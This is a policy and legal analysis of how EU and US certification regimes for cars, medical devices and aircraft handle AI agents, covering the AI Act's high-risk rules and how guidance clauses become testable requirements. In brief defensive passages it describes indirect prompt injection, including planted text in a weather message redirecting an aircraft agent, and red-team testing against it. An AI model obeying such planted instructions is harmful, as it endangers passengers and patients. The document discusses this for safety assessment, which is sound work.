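# Applying General AI Agent Safety Standards in Car, Medical Device and Aircraft Certification

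## How products are certified, and why AI agents are hard to certify

In most of the world, a company may not sell a new model of car, infusion pump or airliner until an outside body has examined and accepted the design. Each kind of product has its own law and approval procedure, together called a sector regime. These regimes are older than modern AI. The United Nations agreement behind most car approvals dates from 1958, and its first regulations covered headlamps.

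Most guidance on AI comes as horizontal standards, which are rules or guidance documents meant for AI in every sector, whether the system sorts job applications or steers a truck. Some now cover AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan several steps and act through tools or controls, with limited human direction. A company that wants to put an agent into a car, a medical device or an aircraft must still satisfy that sector's rules to get the product approved, even if it follows the general guidance.

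### General standards and sector rules

Conformity assessment is how a manufacturer, alone or with an outside body, shows that a product meets its legal requirements. People can easily confuse it with management-system certification, which shows only that an organisation's processes are adequate. An auditor who certifies a company's AI management is satisfied with how the company handles risk, but may never have run the product.

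European law links standards to conformity assessment through harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A maker who follows a cited standard can claim a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). The maker must still comply with the law, but no longer has to justify its own method in detail.

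Bisconti and Galisai also explain why a horizontal standard is not enough on its own. It can require risk management, logging, robustness tests and a way for humans to step in, but it cannot set the pass mark, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose two layers, in which the horizontal standard defines families of tests and a sector profile supplies the numbers, such as the minimum sensitivity of a triage tool at a stated prevalence of disease. This seems the right division of labour, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the sectors. They also point out the risk that the sector authority and the digital authority will each assume the other is checking a particular control.

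### Three approval systems

Cars offer the clearest case of type approval, in which an authority decides that a design meets the rules, and that decision covers every unit built to it. Under the revised 1958 Agreement (United Nations, 2016), a maker applies to the approval authority of only one country. The maker supplies a detailed description of the type, with drawings, and as many vehicles as the tests need. A technical service, a test organisation designated by the authority, carries out or supervises the tests. The authority picks the variant it expects to perform worst and records its reasons. It must also make sure that the factory can keep producing vehicles that match those tested. It may accept a certificate for the maker's quality management as evidence of this, but not in place of the vehicle tests. Every other country that applies the same regulation must then accept the approval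 without further testing.

The Agreement itself sets no end date for an approval. The authority reviews the maker's production controls at least once every three years, and its inspector may take samples at random. If products fall short of the technical requirements, the country that gave the approval normally has three months to get the fault corrected. If the fault remains, the country must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently. EU law also requires a check on whole vehicles. Seven years after the last update to a passenger car's file, the authority verifies that the type still meets all the rules that apply to it.

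In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and must use "reasonable care" in doing so, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA does not issue type approval or any other approval, but it has run a compliance testing programme since 1968.

For medical devices, the EU relies on notified bodies, which are outside organisations that member states designate to assess products. Makers of most devices in the lowest risk class can declare conformity themselves. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, most devices that are or contain software fall into a higher class and need a notified body. Their makers can choose to have the notified body examine a specimen of the type, with checks on production afterwards,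 or assess their full quality system. According to the report, no maker of a software device is known to choose the specimen route. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so notified bodies came to examine how the maker develops the software and monitors the product after sale. They also review technical files for a sample of devices in the middle classes and for every device in the highest class.

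This practice makes AI agents somewhat easier to certify under the European medical device regime than under vehicle type approval, because the examiner already expects software to change and asks how the maker controls the changes. However, it provides weaker evidence about any single version.

European medical device certificates expire after five years, and the European Commission wants to replace that limit with periodic reviews scaled to risk, according to Taylor's *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* (2026). The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* notes that a notified body could still set an end date where it had good grounds. The proposal is not yet law. According to a Redacción Médica headline of 25 November, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*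 (2026), the European Parliament was due to vote in December. The Commission has already adopted a smaller reform, a regulation of 4 May 2026 on how notified bodies carry out assessments, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). The regulation sets maximum times for assessments, including those of changes to devices already on the market. Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments* adds that the time limit can be paused while the manufacturer answers questions.

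In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself decides whether a medical device can be sold. Most low-risk devices need no application. For a typical medium-risk device, the maker files a premarket notification, called a 510(k), and the FDA clears the device if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Devices in the highest risk class generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data. None of these decisions expires after a set term. The 510(k) route is a poor fit for an AI agent when no earlier device did anything comparable.

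An aircraft maker applies for a type certificate to an aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The authority first decides which airworthiness requirements the design must meet, and it can write special conditions for novel features that existing rules do not cover. The maker then shows compliance with each requirement through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. The certificate covers the type design, including the onboard software, and lasts until the holder surrenders it or the authority suspends or revokes it. The factory needs a separate production approval, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get one, the aircraft must match the type design and be fit to fly. If a dangerous fault is found later, the authority can order every operator of the type to inspect,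 modify or stop flying the aircraft.

| System | Who decides | What the decision covers | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, UN 1958 Agreement | National approval authority, with tests by a technical service | A type of vehicle, system or part | Before sale | No fixed term; review of production at least every three years |
| Medical devices, EU | Notified body; the maker alone for most lowest-risk devices | The maker's quality system and technical files, or a specimen of the type | Before sale | At most five years per certificate |
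| Medical devices, US | FDA | A device, by clearance, De Novo or premarket approval | Before sale; most low-risk devices are exempt | No fixed term |
| Aircraft | Aviation authority, such as the FAA or EASA | The type design; separate approvals for the factory and each aircraft | Before aircraft of the type enter normal service | Until surrender, suspension or revocation |

### A fixed design, examined once

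In all these systems, examiners look at a defined design once, and the law then presumes that each unit matches it. Under the 1958 Agreement, the maker has to certify that every vehicle is "identical with the approved product". Even the European device rules, which also emphasize process, tie certificates to devices the maker has described in a file.

The main risk with physical products arises in manufacturing. Tools wear out and suppliers send bad batches, so the forty-thousandth car may differ from the ones the technical service tested. Production checks exist to catch such differences. Every software copy matches the tested version exactly when it leaves the factory, so the main risk is that the design changes later, possibly in every unit at once. Regulators met this problem before language models, when carmakers began sending updates over the air.

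Learned models pose a further difficulty even if nobody updates them. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Engineers can make a laboratory run repeatable by fixing the random seed and the software versions, but such a run often fails to reproduce the conditions of real use. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. An examiner who accepts this definition certifies that the product's behaviour stays within a stated range, rather than what it will do in a given test, and somebody has to decide how wide that range may be.

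The worst case is also harder to identify for an AI agent. In a brake test, an engineer can reason that the heaviest variant of a vehicle will be the hardest to stop. But when an agent accepts ordinary language, nobody can say in advance which conversation or sequence of tool calls will produce its worst behavior.

### What an agent consists of

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits of AI agents. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and orders them. It calls outside tools, such as databases or other software, which the paper describes as the critical difference from a language model on its own. It carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one. Its actions change something outside itself, and it adjusts its plan according to the results. The paper also notes that the EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, does not define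 agents and regulates them like any other AI system.

Suppose one company builds a language-model agent and wants to sell it in three products. In a car, the agent plans the journey and warns the driver about conditions ahead. In a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, it reads the patient's monitor and recommends a new rate to the nurse. In an aircraft, it checks weather and fuel and suggests to the pilots where to divert. The company also plans versions that act rather than advise. The car agent would change speed and lane, the pump agent would set the rate itself, and the aircraft agent would enter the new route into the flight computer.

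In the advisory version, a person can stop a bad recommendation before it causes harm, though a tired nurse who has seen two hundred good ones may not check the next. In the acting version, no one reviews the agent's decision before it takes effect. This version is also more likely to count as a safety component, which is roughly a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers them. EU lawmakers amended the exact definition in 2026.

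To approve any of these products, an authority would need to know the approved configuration, meaning the exact set of model weights, prompts, tools, permissions, software and operating limits that the approval covers. The following could change in the pump after approval:

- The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. Further training can shift its answers on any subject, including subjects that the training did not touch.
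- The prompt is the standing text of instructions. An edit to one sentence could make the agent recommend a rate where it used to call the nurse.
- Tools connect the agent to other systems, such as the hospital's drug database. The hospital can add one, and the owner of an existing tool can alter what it returns.
- Permissions fix what the agent may do without asking. If the company lets it change the rate by 20 per cent where it could previously only advise, the adviser has become an actor with no change to the model at all.
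- Stored memory holds notes from earlier sessions, for instance that a certain ward prefers slow adjustments.
- A remotely hosted model may answer the harder questions. It runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier can replace it overnight.
- The surroundings include the patients, the staff, the drugs in use and the other devices on the ward.

An approval file for a conventional pump would contain most of its software and operating limits, but it would have no entry for a memory that grows or a model the maker does not have.

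### Four kinds of change

Existing regimes can mostly handle a company's updates to its own agent, because the company chose the change, can describe it and can test the new version before release. The 1958 Agreement requires the holder of an approval to report any change in the recorded particulars without delay, and the authority then decides how to treat it. The open question is which updates need a new approval. The AI Act's test is whether the update is a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance, or a change of intended purpose. Medical regulators also accept a predetermined change control plan, which lists in advance the changes that the maker may make without a new application. The main difficulty is the number of updates, since a software company may want to release every week and an assessment can take months.

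A supplier may instead change the underlying model. A supplier who alters a brake pad has to ship new pads, which the car maker can inspect, but a supplier of a hosted model can change it without shipping anything. Nannini and colleagues observe that an agent built on another firm's general-purpose model gives EU law two objects to regulate, the model and the agent, and that different companies with different duties may be responsible for them. In the example, the company that holds the pump's approval might learn of the new model from a change in the pump's behaviour. Unless the company keeps its own copy of the weights, or has a contract that freezes the version and requires notice of changes, its approval covers a model it does not control.

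The system may also adapt in use without anyone deciding that it should. After a year, two pumps that left the factory identical but work on different wards have different memories and may give different advice about the same patient, so they are in effect two designs. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the AI Act. They wrote in April 2026, before that year's amendments, but the difficulty comes as much from the technology as from the wording of the law. Much depends on what counts as traceable. A maker could log every memory, limit what memories may affect, or erase them each night, and an assessor might accept an agent restricted in this way. Such restrictions would also make the agent less useful, which gives makers a commercial reason to avoid them.

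Lastly, the product may stay the same while its surroundings change. The hospital may start to stock the drug at double the concentration, a city may repaint its lanes, or an airline may open a route over terrain that the test pilots never saw. Older products face this too, but a brake works much the same on a new road, whereas a learned model is reliable only to the extent that its surroundings resemble the data it learned from. Makers of automated systems try to set limits through an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and approved to operate. These limits help only if somebody notices when the product is operating outside them. A duty to report design changes does not help, because the design has not changed. Of the usual instruments, only in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of data on how an approved product performs in use, can detect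 this problem.

A full new evaluation after every change would often cost too much. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards separate what a maker can monitor continuously through data from the product, what needs a structured test at intervals, and what needs a formal reassessment because it affects the product's purpose, risks or performance. The maker would write the rule for deciding between these in advance. It would also keep a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and revise it whenever it retrains the model or operating conditions change. For the pump, the company would have to state before the first sale how large a shift in the agent's recommendations would require it to go back to the notified body.

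## Finding which EU law governs the agent

Before the pump company can decide which changes it should take back to the notified body, it has to know which requirements the agent must meet. In the EU, the sector's own law always applies, and the AI Act may add further duties. That depends first on a test in Article 6(1) of the Act, and then on which half of an annex to the Act lists the sector law.

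EU lawmakers changed both in the summer of 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Commentators date it to May, June or July, depending on which stage they count. According to the regulation, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, decided on 29 June. The final text is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

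An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. Annex III separately lists systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or border control. An agent that is high-risk under neither provision must still comply with the sector law, but not with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

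### Safety components and regulated products

An agent is itself a product if a company sells it separately, for a purpose of its own, and a sector law regulates it directly. For example, software that recommends drug doses and works with any maker's pump would itself be a medical device. Such an agent meets the first condition whether or not it has a safety function. An agent built into one company's pump is a component, so it meets the condition only if it is a safety component.

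The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says an agent can be high-risk however it reaches the customer, including as a software update, an add-on or a remote service. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the draft as requiring makers to assess multi-agent systems from end to end. On that reading, a company could not keep the planning module out of the high-risk class by separating it from the module that moves the pump. The draft dates from May, before the amendments became law, and even the final guidelines will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the companion part on general principles, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

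A component can count as a safety component through its purpose or through the consequences of its failure. The original Act included any component that "fulfils a safety function" but did not define that phrase. Under the amended definition, a component fulfils a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or to property. The provider, the company that puts its name on the system, sets that purpose in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. The European Union made the change because the old wording could have made more systems high-risk than their dangers justified (recital 7). A new paragraph in Article 6 also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

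The exclusions narrow the definition of a safety component less than the list suggests, because the paragraph after the list still includes any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of two AI systems for home heating. One tunes the combustion in a gas appliance to save energy. It has no safety purpose, but if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide, it is a safety component. The other learns when the household is at home and schedules the heating. It is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

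The treatment of property is unresolved. The definition covers danger to property, but the paragraph that brings systems back mentions only health and safety. Read literally, that paragraph would not bring back a convenience agent whose failure could ruin a warehouse full of goods but hurt nobody.

An agent's permissions matter more than its name in deciding whether it is a safety component. A pump agent that can set the drug rate can set the wrong one, even if the company calls it an assistant. The advisory version is less clear. The Commission counts incorrect outputs, drift and delays as failures if the danger is more than theoretical. The nurse's check lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, so a cautious company would treat the advisory version as a safety component too.

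### Outside assessment

Many EU product laws share a set of assessment procedures, called modules, lettered A to H. Under module A, which suits simple, low-risk products, the maker assesses the product alone. The other modules involve an outside body at some stage. If the sector law allows the maker to use module A without further conditions, the agent is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

Some laws allow a maker to use module A (self-assessment) only if it follows harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement. The Commission treats products under these laws as meeting the third-party assessment condition, even if the maker uses module A instead of hiring a notified body. Otherwise a company could change its agent's risk class by choosing a different assessment route.

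Under the 2026 regulation, high-risk status alone does not oblige a maker to hire a notified body where the sector law offers a choice. To keep that choice, the maker must also follow harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until such standards or specifications exist, the maker cannot opt out of using a notified body. The regulation also removes from the high-risk category products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

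### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two sections. Section A contains laws that follow the EU's common template for product rules, including those for medical devices, lifts and toys. Section B mostly contains laws with their own approval systems, such as those for cars, aircraft and trains.

If the sector law is in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply alongside it. Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Other articles require the provider to run a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The maker follows the sector's usual procedure, and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it.

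Three provisions let the maker avoid doing the same work twice. Article 8(2) allows it to combine the AI Act's testing and documentation with what the sector law already requires. Article 9(10) does the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for quality management. The pump company could therefore keep one risk file covering the hazards of the agent, the motor and the tubing. The Commission must publish guidelines on how to use these provisions by 1 August 2027.

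They merge the paperwork but leave both sets of requirements in force. A new power also lets the Commission limit a particular AI Act duty where a Section A law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify the products, duties and conditions in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. Parliament or the Council can veto these acts. A maker cannot decide for itself that its sector's rules are good enough and skip the matching AI Act duty.

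Article 25(4) of the AI Act bears on the supplier problem because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. As in the original Act, suppliers of general-purpose models cannot avoid this duty by releasing them under an open-source licence. The 2026 regulation added fines for breaches and expressly listed AI models among the supplies covered. This gives the pump company a legal basis for demanding test access and documents from the firm that hosts its model. The article does not oblige the supplier to freeze the model, so the company would still have to negotiate that.

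The maker also needs an assessor qualified for agents. Notified bodies already designated under a Section A law may assess high-risk AI on certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They apply by type of technology, using a list of codes. One code covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". A language-model agent seems to fit both, so its maker would be wise to look for a body that holds both codes.

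Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from nearly all of the AI Act. Articles 102 to 109 instead amend the sector laws, so that the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws about AI safety components. This duty binds the Commission, not carmakers or aircraft makers. It is also fairly weak, since the Commission can take a requirement into account and still adapt it heavily. Articles 102 to 109 have applied since 27 July 2026, but they set no deadline for the Commission to write any rules. Recital 27 says only that the sector rules will incorporate matching requirements "in due course".

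The 2026 regulation added one provision that applies to Section B products sooner. Under Article 60a, a member state may allow makers to test high-risk AI in real conditions to see whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. The state must first adopt a framework for these tests and notify the Commission, and each maker must agree a test plan with the authority. A company could use this provision to test its car agent on public roads, but it would still need type approval to sell the car.

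### August 2028 and the car industry

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because standards and national authorities were not ready. Annex I includes vehicle law, but of machinery, vehicles and medical devices, only medical devices will face the high-risk duties directly. VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn’t a way to just buy time*, a compliance vendor's article written during the negotiations, gave the 2028 date for all three.

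On 2 August 2028, Article 6(1) will start to apply and a car agent may become high-risk in law, but Article 2(2) exempts it from the high-risk requirements. The European Commission may have added to the confusion by using lane assistance as an example of a safety component. It explains only towards the end of the draft that Section B products are exempt from the requirements.

AI requirements for cars will have to come through vehicle approval rules, and could arrive before or after August 2028. A carmaker that plans only for that date may prepare for the wrong law and could miss an earlier change in the vehicle rules.

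### The test on four agents

The table applies the test to the acting versions of the pump, car and aircraft agents, and to a fourth agent that drives a warehouse forklift and brakes when someone steps into its path.

| Agent | Safety component? | Outside assessment? | Section of Annex I | Position from 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the rate of an infusion pump | Yes, a wrong rate can injure the patient | Yes, by a notified body | A | Medical device law and the AI Act's high-risk rules together |
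| Changes a car's speed and lane | Yes, a wrong move can cause a crash | Yes, by a type-approval authority | B | Vehicle approval law, with any AI rules added to it |
| Enters a new route into an aircraft's flight computer | Probably, since a bad route can endanger the flight | Yes, by EASA | B | Aviation law, with any AI rules added to it |
| Drives a forklift and brakes for people | Yes, braking is meant to prevent injury | Yes, by a notified body | B, since 27 July 2026 | Machinery law, with AI requirements that the Commission must add by then |

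The pump's maker is the only one of the four that will have to satisfy the AI Act directly. That could change, because the Commission has proposed moving medical device law to Section B as well. Designs already on sale by August 2028 have a grace period, which ends if the maker changes them significantly.

Whether an advisory agent in a car performs a safety function can depend on its purpose. Warning the driver of ice ahead is a safety function because it is meant to prevent harm, whereas planning a journey is a convenience. Article 2(2) exempts only high-risk systems from most of the Act. Read literally, this has the odd result that an agent that merely plans the route is subject to the Act's general rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content, while an agent that steers the car is not.

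For aircraft, the 2026 regulation made what the European Union calls a technical correction. The original AI Act required the Commission to consider the high-risk requirements when using some of its powers under the civil aviation regulation, including those over aircraft design. The correction extends this duty to seven more articles, which cover areas such as flight crews, air operations and aerodromes. It changes little for approving the onboard agent, but future rules on how crews work with such agents must now take the AI Act into account. Recital 44 leaves aviation's existing authorities and procedures in place.

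Until July 2026, the forklift agent would have been in the same position as the pump, because the machinery law, Regulation 2023/1230, was in Section A. The agent's braking function closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples, a vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person. The regulation applies from 2027 and requires independent assessment of machines that use AI in safety functions, according to CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*.

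A forklift agent could still come under the AI Act if it also scored drivers' performance or assigned tasks according to their behaviour, because it would then probably fall under the employment heading of Annex III. Article 2(2) does not exempt systems that are high-risk for that reason, and the rules for them apply from 2 December 2027.

### The dispute over machinery

The European Union justifies the machinery move by citing possible overlaps between the two laws. Industry had complained about duplicated duties, and the complaint has some merit. A forklift maker already has to assess the risk that its machine will hit someone. Under the AI Act, it would have had to assess the same risk again, against requirements written for every kind of AI, and show an assessor that it had met both sets of requirements.

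The trade union federation industriAll Europe wrote to one of Parliament's negotiators that the Act already contained "tailored mechanisms" against duplication, and that existing product safety law was not enough to control the risks of AI. Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) address only part of the industry's complaint, since they let a maker combine its files but remove no requirements. The regulation that moved machinery out of Section A also created a power to limit duplicated duties, which addresses most of the rest. Lawmakers could have used that power and left machinery in Section A. In recital 42, they explain the move only by referring to the "specific nature" of the sector. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) attributes it to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

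Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that workers' protection is uncertain until August 2028, because the AI Act's safeguards no longer apply to machinery and the Commission has not yet written replacements.

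Much of that wait comes from the postponement, not the move. The high-risk rules for all Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028, so the forklift maker would have had no such duties before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move does make the outcome on that date less certain. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery law through delegated acts, which must apply by then. If the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council objects, the regulation has no provision that restores the AI Act's own requirements in the meantime.

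On paper, the replacement is stronger than what cars and aircraft get. The delegated acts have a deadline and must ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. They must reflect Articles 8 to 15, and also the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. But some duties are missing from that list, including the written agreements between providers and model suppliers under Article 25, and the duty under Article 26 for employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the regulation, is therefore too generous in describing the protection as relocated and not dropped. The unions' case would be stronger if it rested on these missing duties, because they will still be missing after any limbo ends.

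Lawmakers also decided that, until machinery has harmonised standards or common specifications of its own for AI, a maker that follows those written for the AI Act can claim a presumption of conformity with the machinery law's AI requirements. The forklift company therefore does not have to wait for a second set of standards. Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can show how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They are right about the period before the delegated acts apply, because the machinery law will not yet contain the AI requirements that the standards would help makers meet.

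They also warn that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition includes it because emergency braking is meant to prevent injury.

Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a different criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She argues that the reform mainly bought time, although the Act's real faults lie in its design. Standards remain unfinished, and those in preparation are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare and law enforcement. She accepts that a single assessment under both laws would be simpler, but doubts that enough notified bodies will be qualified to carry it out. She thinks a provider that could not comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still lack it when the new deadline arrives.

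Her criticism fits the pump company well, because the company depends on both the standards and the notified bodies. It fits the forklift maker less well, because moving machinery to Section B changed which law the maker must follow as well as the date. But the forklift maker still has to design its agent before it knows the wording of the AI requirements, which the Commission has until August 2028 to put into effect.

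## Turning agent guidance into requirements an assessor can check

The pump company now knows that it must satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act, but neither gives it a test to run. Article 14 of the Act, for example, requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. A notified body cannot check that until somebody specifies which mistakes the nurse has to catch, how many of them, and how quickly. Most general guidance on agents also leaves companies to work out such details.

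### What the general documents require

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans for industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation until 2 April, and planned sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. According to Nannini and colleagues, the request for comments on security covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The programme page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes the guidelines as voluntary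 and as a contribution to standards that industry will write. At its launch, the initiative identified some threats for a pump company to consider but set no requirements that an assessor could check.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gave more detailed advice in January 2026, in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide when a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. This framework is voluntary too. The pump company could adopt the advice on approval points as written, but it would have to work out for itself how large a rate change needs the nurse's approval.

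ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors can certify a company against it, and companies often cite it as a sign of compliance. But a certificate gives the pump company no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the EU has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace a European quality management standard, because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people outside it. They overstate the contrast somewhat, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society.

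Of all these documents, only the European standards written for the AI Act can change a company's legal position. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows it can now claim a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The public-comment draft allowed medical device makers to build on the quality system they already run under ISO 13485, their own standard. Carmakers and aircraft makers gain no legal advantage from EN 18286, because Article 17 does not bind them.

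The six standards that deal more directly with the agent have taken longer. They cover risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, and a group of topics that includes logging and human oversight. All were still working drafts when Nannini and colleagues reviewed the programme in January 2026, and the risk management draft alone had received more than 400 requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote at the public enquiry stage, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wanted the Commission to make the drafting more open.

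EN 18286 is of limited use without the other standards. Its enquiry draft required a provider to identify every legal requirement that applied to its system and choose a way of meeting each one, but the methods for meeting most of those requirements belong in the other standards.

### From a clause to a test

Suppose some guidance says that an agent should have access only to the tools it needs. The company wants to apply this to the version of the pump agent that sets the rate itself. It could proceed as follows:

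1. The company checks how strongly the clause binds it. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so the company may have to turn advice into a requirement of its own.
2. It names the hazard in this product. Here, the agent might set a rate above the safe limit for the drug.
3. It writes a claim that a test could prove false: whatever the model produces, the agent cannot exceed the limit that the hospital pharmacist entered.
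4. It chooses a measure, in this case the number of over-limit commands that reach the pump's motor.
5. It sets a threshold, which for this hazard should be zero.
6. It gathers evidence. Engineers bypass the model, send forbidden commands straight to the pump's interface and record what the motor does.
7. It finds an assessor who can judge that evidence, here a notified body with medical and software expertise.

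Whether an assessor can check a claim depends largely on its wording. For example, no experiment could show that "The agent follows the principle of least privilege" is false.

The table applies the same steps to five common clauses. The thresholds are illustrations, and no authority has set them.

| Step | Human oversight | Least necessary tool access | Action logs | Resistance to malicious instructions | Ability to stop the agent |
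|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Pump agent that advises | Pump agent that sets the rate | Car agent that changes speed and lane | Aircraft agent that enters routes | Car agent that changes speed and lane |
| Hazard | The nurse accepts a harmful rate | The agent exceeds the drug's safe limit | Nobody can explain a crash | Text planted in a weather message changes the route | The car halts in a fast lane |
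| Claim | Nurses catch harmful recommendations before the rate changes | No model output can cause a forbidden action | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did and on what information | Planted text cannot cause the agent to enter an unsafe route | The driver can take control away at any time and the car stays safe |
| Measure | Share of planted errors that nurses catch | Forbidden commands that succeed | Share of staged incidents that the log explains | Unsafe routes entered under attack | Time until the agent loses control, and what the car does next |
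| Threshold | 95%, and more for the most dangerous drugs | Zero | All of them, with ten entries a second | Zero in an agreed set of attacks | Half a second, then a controlled move to a safe place |
| Evidence | Trial on a simulated ward, late in the shift | Tests that bypass the model | Reconstruction by people who did not see the incident | Attacks by an independent team | Track tests at several speeds and in traffic |
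| Assessor | Notified body | Notified body | Technical service | EASA | Technical service |
| Result | Needs a sector threshold | Transfers unchanged | Contents transfer, but timing and storage need sector thresholds | Needs a sector threshold | Conflicts with sector practice unless rewritten |

The clause on tool access transfers well because the control is outside the model. Nannini and colleagues point out that a line in the prompt telling an agent not to delete files is not a security control, since the model may not follow it. An agent that summarises email should connect through an interface that can only read the inbox. The pump's interface can likewise reject rates above a set limit, and an assessor can test this without understanding the model. The sector still has to supply the limit for each drug, but hospitals already program such limits into their pumps.

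This control does not stop the agent from choosing a rate that is within the limit but wrong for the patient. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, who found that current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold. The company would need separate evidence about the agent's choices within the permitted range.

Human oversight is harder to measure. A confirmation button proves only that the nurse could have refused. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the person in charge can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A trial with planted errors would show whether nurses were in that position. If they caught only 80 of every 100 errors, the company would have to add another safeguard.

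The draft international guidance on oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, assumes a system with clear boundaries that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. That fits the advisory pump agent, which recommends one rate at a time, much better than the acting version, which may take a dozen steps before anyone looks. Article 14 does not always require advance approval, but Nannini and colleagues argue that a review afterwards is not enough when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. Infusing a drug is irreversible because a nurse cannot take it back once it has entered the vein.

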